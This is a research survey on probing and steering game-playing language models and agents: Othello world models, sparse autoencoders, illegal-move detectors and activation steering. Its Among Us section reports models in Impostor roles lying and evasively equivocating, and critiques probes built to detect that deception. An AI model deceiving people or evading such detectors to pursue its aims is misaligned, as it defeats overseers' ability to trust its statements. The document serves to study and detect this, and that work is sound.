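Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that even nearly perfect predictions are poor evidence of a world model. Their example is a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of anything, would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

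Checking several moves ahead exposes the problem. Suppose each column can hold six discs, and column 1 has four discs on board A and two on board B. Any column is a legal next move on both boards, but playing the next three discs in column 1 is legal only on B. The random program accepts that sequence on both boards, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. In the distinction test, two sequences of moves lead to different positions, and the model has to recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them. If $D$ is the set of the shortest such continuations, its score is

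$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number in } D \text{ that the model accepts after the first sequence only}}{\text{number in } D}.$$

The random program scores zero. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same position, and the model should accept the same continuations after both.

Their main example is a set of models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was possible, and probes seemed to find the taxi's current location in the models' activations. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

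According to a summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the results for Othello depend on the training data. The model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games didn't have this problem. Expert games cover a narrower range of positions than random games, so a model trained on them is less likely to learn what happens outside that range.

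This criticism therefore applies much more to the championship model than to the one behind the best probe results. It also shows that testing a probe only on familiar games can give too favourable a picture. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a model "sound" only if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence. Random test games can't establish this, so the paper searches for sequences that make the model fail.

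### Features without labels

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that looks for patterns in activations without labels. It re-expresses the activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a feature $f_i$ that is zero or positive. Training minimises

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

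The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. There may be thousands of features, but only a small share are active for any one input. Researchers hope this sparsity gives each feature a meaning that people can understand.

Othello is a useful test of this hope because linear probes had already shown which facts about the board can be read from the model. They could accurately read 180 facts of the form "this square is empty", "mine" or "yours". In an early attempt, only 9 of the autoencoder's features matched one of these facts, and all 9 were about empty squares. Changes to the training raised the number to 33.

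The penalty may explain part of this. Suppose B4 and C4 usually belong to the same player, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Two separate features add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the second term, while one feature for the pair adds $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty therefore favors a single feature for the pair, even if the model represents the two squares separately.

*Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* proposes testing instead whether all the features together are enough to reconstruct the board. Cao and colleagues applied a test of this kind to eight autoencoder designs, which scored between 0.46 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The early result therefore depended partly on how the researchers built the autoencoder and what they counted as success. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better than linear probes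 for finding features that combine several facts. Still, the early result shows that a feature can have a clear meaning without matching a fact the researcher wanted to know.

### Detecting illegal moves

Most of this work tests whether a model represents the board at one moment. Cao and colleagues at Harvard asked whether its activations also show that a move has broken the rules. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move legal only for the opponent.

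First they let the Othello-GPT trained on random games play 1,000 games against itself, and 885 were legal throughout. An error rate of 0.01 percent per move would lead one to expect about 994, since $0.9999^{60} \approx 0.994$. But that rate describes the model's top prediction, whereas here the software drew each move at random from the model's probabilities, so it sometimes picked an unlikely, illegal one. (The main text also gives 7.1 percent as the probability of an illegal next move late in the game, but the appendix defines the same curve as cumulative over the game.)

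The researchers took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one. They trained a linear probe on the activations after layer 5 to tell legal moves from illegal ones, and it classified 89 percent correctly. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means that in a random pair of one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one as more likely to be illegal 94 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. A second probe also identified the kind of violation, with 78 percent accuracy.

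Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the list of 512 activations at move $t$. The software compares this distance with the average for legal games at the same point. It turned out that an unusually short step was a sign of an illegal move. The final score compares the four steps starting with the suspect move with the four before it.

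This detector had an overall AUROC of 0.68. It did best on moves that trapped nothing (0.76) and worse on occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the steps in sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised the overall AUROC to 0.75 with the best of the eight designs.

These figures are above chance but too low for practical use. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the raw activations, the detector caught 66 percent of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32 percent of legal ones. It can score 50 moves per game, so in a game with one illegal move, it would probably catch that move but also flag about 16 legal ones. It also needs three more moves before it can compute a score, so it couldn't block an illegal move in time.

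The test also leaves out illegal moves that the model makes itself, which matter most for monitoring. The researchers chose illegal moves at random and inserted them into the games, so the model probably gave most of them a very low probability. When the model makes an illegal move itself, it may be because its internal board is wrong, and the move may then look normal in its activations. The 115 games in which the model itself made an illegal move could be used to check this.

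### From Othello to large agents

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and that different models learned very similar features. The original result therefore extends beyond one small network. But all seven models were trained on Othello moves, unlike a general-purpose model playing a game it has only read about. Othello-GPT learned one set of rules from 20 million games, while an agent in ALFWorld may know the microwave rule only from a few failed commands.

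The methods used to study Othello and chess models transfer to other games better than the findings do. Researchers with access to a model's weights can train a probe on any game whose program records the true state, compare the probe with a control, and then edit the model's activations. Usually, only the companies that own the strongest commercial models can do this with them.

Controls also need more care with an agent that reads text. Othello-GPT's input never stated where the discs were, so the model had to work out the position. An agent's input may state that the mug is on the countertop, and a probe that finds the mug may only be picking up those words. Probing for facts the agent has to infer, or looking at cases where its answer is wrong, would be more informative. If a probe trained on other objects found the matchbook in the Atlantis Room while the model answered "the Studio",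 the model would have had the information and failed to use it.

Agents can also track a game in written notes, outside their activations. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the coordinates of objects in ARC-AGI-3 and reread them on later turns. A probe might find no trace of an object between those readings, even though the agent could still look up its position.

Karvonen points out that chess is a well-defined system without the ambiguity of natural language. The two differ most on questions about an agent's aims. A game's program records where every piece is but not whether a player means to keep a promise, so a probe for intentions has no equally reliable labels to train on.

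## Steering an acting agent through its activations

Researchers have changed the next move of Othello and chess models by adding a direction to their activations. This method, called activation steering, might also control a game agent without a new instruction, more training or a filter on its actions. But an agent takes many actions in a row, and its success often depends on things that are harder to label than the position of a disc on a board.

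### Finding a direction and adding it

The simplest method is the one Karvonen used to find his chess model's skill vector. For a game agent, a researcher could take a set of successful runs and a set of failed ones, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first at one layer:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{success}} - \bar{h}_{\text{failure}}.$$

While the agent plays, the software replaces the activations $h$ at that layer with

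$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and the later layers continue from $h'$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards failure.

This example uses two activations, though a real layer has thousands. If activations average $(3, 1)$ over successful runs and $(1, 1)$ over failed runs, then $v = (2, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, steering changes activations of $(1.5, 2)$ to $(2.5, 2)$.

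The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. If most of the successful runs took place in kitchens, adding $v$ will also make the activations more like those in a kitchen.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of steering methods, also uses such a vector for detection. It multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $v$ and adds up the results to get a score. In the example, the activations score 3 before the push and 5 after it, and a higher score means they look more like those of a successful run. A direction can be good for detection but useless for control, because detection only reads the activations, whereas control requires that changing them also changes what the agent does.

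Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering at a constant strength could make a model repeat one word, such as "Since". Xie's remedy was to start with strong steering and weaken it with each word the model generates.

### One push, five steps

An agent that usually gets each step right can still fail most of its tasks, as with SIMA 2's chains of instructions. The table shows what steering might do for an agent that must get five steps right in a row. All the probabilities are invented, on the assumption that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the run.

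| Steering | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% at every step | 33% |
| At step 3 only | 85% at step 3, 80% at the others | 35% |
| At every step | 85% at every step | 44% |
| At every step, with a side effect | 85% at steps 1 to 4, 50% at step 5 | 26% |

When the push helps at every step, a gain of 5 points per step becomes a gain of almost 12 points for the whole task. In the last row, the push helps at the first four of the five steps, but it makes the agent's wording less precise at the final step, which needs an exact command. As a result, the agent finishes less often than it would without steering.

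In a real game, each action also changes what the agent sees next. Steering that makes the agent explore more may take it into rooms that none of the recorded runs reached, where the same vector might have a different effect. The agent can undo the effect of steering, too. If steering at step 3 sends it to the microwave instead of the stove, it may walk back at step 4 if it still treats the stove as the way to heat a mug. Researchers have to run the whole task many times to measure the effect of steering an agent, whereas they can see the effect right away when a model gives only a single answer.

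### Which steps lead to success?

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) tried both detection and steering on an agent that takes many steps. They trained the small model Llama-2-7B to imitate expert runs in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text environment with school science tasks such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity.

The result of a run doesn't show which steps were good. In one run, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly searched the shelves first, then tried to open a drawer that didn't exist. To judge each step separately, Kaur and colleagues had the agent continue from that step several times and averaged the final rewards. If eight of ten continuations succeed completely and the other two earn nothing, the step's reward $r$ is 0.8.

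They then had to decide which rewards count as success. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a set of known ones. For each step, it gives two p-values:

$$p_s = \frac{1 + \text{number of known successful steps with reward} \le r}{1 + \text{number of known successful steps}},$$

$$p_f = \frac{1 + \text{number of known failing steps with reward} \ge r}{1 + \text{number of known failing steps}}.$$

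A step counts as successful if $p_s$ is at least 0.1 and $p_f$ is below 0.1, and as failing if the reverse is true. Suppose there are 19 known steps of each kind, and the new step has a reward of 0.8. If nine of the successful steps have a reward of 0.8 or less, $p_s = 10/20 = 0.5$. If none of the failing steps reaches 0.8, $p_f = 1/20 = 0.05$, so the new step counts as successful.

This rule mislabels at most 10 percent of successful steps and at most 10 percent of failing steps. The guarantee holds only if the new steps resemble the already labeled ones and those labels are correct. Steps that fit both groups, or neither, get no label.

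Kaur and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the model's 32 layers at each step number to tell from the agent's activations whether the step was successful or failing. The table shows the percent accuracy of some of these probes.

| Environment | Layer | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
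| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 8 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 75 | 50 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 32 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 75 | 100 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 95 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| ALFWorld | 32 | 95 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 75 |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that success and failure become linearly separable in a model trained for such tasks. They suggest that the probes did worse in ALFWorld because it gives a reward only at the end, while ScienceWorld also rewards partial progress, which makes its labels more precise.

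The probes were most accurate at step 2, when the agent had hardly done anything (in ScienceWorld, its first step is always just to reply "OK" to its instructions). A probe that can predict success this early may be detecting which tasks are easy, not whether the agent is making progress. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would distinguish the two.

The number of test steps also seems to have been small. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5, as it would be with 20 test steps per probe. If so, a probe that scored 75 percent could have a true accuracy from about 51 to 91 percent, and the differences between layers may be due to chance.

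### A gain of 1.1 percent

Besides using probes for detection, Kaur and colleagues tested control in ScienceWorld. They computed a direction from the contrast between successful and failing runs and added it to the agent's activations at step 3, where the two kinds of run began to diverge. This raised the agent's accuracy by 1.1 percent.

On the same tasks, sampling several attempts and choosing the best raised accuracy by 2.8 percent, further training on successful attempts by 4.2 percent, and training on pairs of better and worse attempts by 6.8 percent. Kaur and colleagues call steering competitive because it takes much less compute, but that is generous for a gain of 1.1 percent, less than half the next smallest. They report neither a margin of error nor the effect of a random vector of the same size, so the gain may not come from the direction they found.

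They give examples of what steering may have changed. In one task, the agent had to measure a substance's temperature and then put the substance in the right box. The unsteered agent did things in the wrong order and got stuck in a loop because it wrongly believed it had the thermometer, while the steered agent finished the task. Two chosen examples can't establish that steering reliably prevents such mistakes, but if it does, it would improve grounding as well as control.

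A steering direction may be useful even if the gain is small. In the invented five-step task, a push at step 3 alone added only 2 points, compared with almost 12 when a push helped at every step. Kaur and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave steering at several steps to future work.

### Gambles and offers

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had more success steering single-move choices. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, with 40 agents in each condition.

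In the lottery game, an agent chooses between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning $n$ tokens or nothing. The two options are worth the same on average when $n = 100$. Fan and colleagues raised $n$ and recorded the value at which the agents switched to the gamble. A lower value means the agent is more willing to take risks.

The researchers compared three ways of changing this point. The first was to put a persona in the prompt, such as an agent who "slightly likes to take risks". The second was to turn up two sparse autoencoder features whose labels mention risk. The third was to add the direction that a linear probe had learned from the model's own safe and risky choices.

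| Method | Switching point in tokens |
|---|---|
| No steering | about 125 |
| "Barely" risk-taking persona | no effect |
| "Slightly" risk-taking persona | 20 to 25 |
| Autoencoder features, moderate strength | from about 75 |
| Autoencoder features, greater strength | 65 to 70 |
| Probe direction | about 30 to 200, depending on strength |

The persona had a larger effect than the autoencoder features, but changing one word in it shifted the result from no effect to extreme risk-taking. The features gave finer control, and the probe gave the finest, missing the intended switching point by about 2 tokens on average. This precision is partly because Fan and colleagues tried different steering strengths for each target and measured the agents' choices until those came close enough to it.

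Stronger prompts didn't give the same control. Adding six worked examples left the switching point between 97 and 101 tokens, even when the choice in all six was the gamble. Asking the model to reason first made it more cautious and moved the switching point to about 140. These tests ran on different software, where the unprompted model switched at around 100 instead of 125, so only the size of each change can be compared with the table.

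In the ultimatum game, another player has 100 tokens and offers the agent some of them. If the agent refuses, neither player gets anything. Without steering, the agents accepted offers above a threshold of about 30 tokens. A persona described as altruistic lowered the threshold to 10, and worked examples with reasoning could set it between 10 and 40. Steering along the probe direction moved it between 30 and 60. In this game, a good prompt was about as useful as steering. Fan and colleagues also amplified a feature labelled as altruistic, but they give no figure for how far this moved the threshold.

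They treat accepting a low offer as a sign of altruism, but a completely selfish player would also accept 10 tokens, because the alternative is nothing. The probe learned from examples labelled only "accept" or "reject", so its direction may represent the answer "accept" rather than a wish to help. Similarly, the lottery probe's direction might simply make the model more likely to answer "Risky Option". Testing that direction on gambles with different wording and a different answer format would help settle this.

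Side effects limit how strongly researchers can steer a model. Fan and colleagues warn that turning a feature up too much produces nonsense, and that steering can also affect other features because the autoencoder doesn't separate them perfectly. Steering can also fail to help. When they turned up three features for creativity, the model's ideas for using a brick scored 0.23 points lower on a ten-point scale. Asking the model to reason first raised the score by 1.52 points.

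These results concern control over single choices only. They do not show whether the same steering would keep an agent equally willing to take risks over 20 gambles in a row, as it sees its losses mount.

### Impostors

Among Us is a game of hidden roles. Most players are Crewmates, who complete tasks around a map, and a few are Impostors, who try to kill the Crewmates without getting caught. Between rounds, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an Impostor has to deceive the others to survive.

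In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game. The prompts explain the rules and each player's aim but don't tell anyone to lie, though an Impostor that has just killed somebody has a good reason to say it was in another room. In their post introducing *Among Us*, they suggest that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at noticing deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) mentions a similar 2023 finding from the game Hoodwinked, where stronger models deceived better mainly by being more persuasive in discussions.

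Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes to detect deception using factual questions, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest model. Although this training data was much simpler than the game, the probes achieved AUROCs above 0.95 on statements from the game (guessing would give 0.5).

The researchers also found two sparse autoencoder features that detected deception well, but steering the model with them didn't make it lie less. The features may respond to deception without contributing to it, or the steering may have been too weak to overcome the Impostor's prompt, which gives the model a reason to lie on every turn. In Othello, by contrast, editing the representation a probe had found changed the model's moves as intended, which showed that the model used that representation.

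Even the detection result needs care, because in this game lying correlates strongly with being an Impostor. A probe could score well by detecting the role, which is in the model's prompt, instead of the lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collects true statements from Impostors and false ones from Crewmates so that the two can be separated. Crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 of their false statements come from replays in which the model had an extra instruction to assert a particular falsehood. The activations for an instructed lie may differ from those for a lie the model tells to pursue its aim in the game.

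*Telling FIBS* also leaves out statements that mislead without containing a falsehood. This makes the labels clearer but probably removes much of the deception. *Lies We Can See* cites a 2026 study of Among Us that found models deceive mostly by equivocating rather than lying outright. An Impostor who answers "I was doing my tasks like everyone else" might be avoiding the question of where it was. A probe that catches only false statements would miss an evasive answer that is technically true.

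### Do sparse autoencoders steer better than simple methods?

The two features that detected deception without reducing it are part of a wider dispute about how well sparse autoencoders work for steering. Researchers hoped that autoencoders would give them many directions, each with a readable label, that they could turn up or down. Wu and colleagues tested this in *AxBench* by comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using ordinary requests rather than games.

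For detection, each method had to recognise whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For control, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the original request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. An answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the request therefore scores 0.

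Prompting gave the best control, followed by fine-tuning. Methods that read activations, such as taking the difference between two average activations, were best at detection. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. Wu and colleagues introduced a method that learns a single direction for both control and detection. It came close to the best methods in both tests, so the result isn't evidence against activation steering in general.

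Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor performance. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds to sport in general, turning it up won't reliably produce text about baseball. They relabelled features by checking which ones were active in Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic. With the new labels, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting.

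Their method also made the test easier, because it kept only the features that best matched a tag. Prompting scored higher on these topics too, so some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. But on the rating for the concept alone, the autoencoders nearly caught up with prompting, which suggests that the labels were also better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research.

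Xie's results are similarly mixed. When the task was to answer in the JSON data format, steering with the difference between two averages succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best autoencoder feature. The autoencoder did better on mathematics problems.

These results are consistent with the lottery results. *AxBench* scores methods on how well they get a concept into an answer, and prompts do this well. Fan and colleagues wanted to control how much risk an agent would take, and their prompts couldn't do that. For a game agent, it therefore makes sense to try a prompt first, but activation steering is more promising when the developer needs to adjust a tendency by degrees.

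A developer who steers an agent also has to watch for damage to its other abilities. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder in a small model. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three made the model write recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholders instead of ingredients and parts. They also found that the model could pass the usual checks for repeated text and unusual length even when its vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety. An agent damaged in this way might write fluent plans that never name the object it has to pick up.
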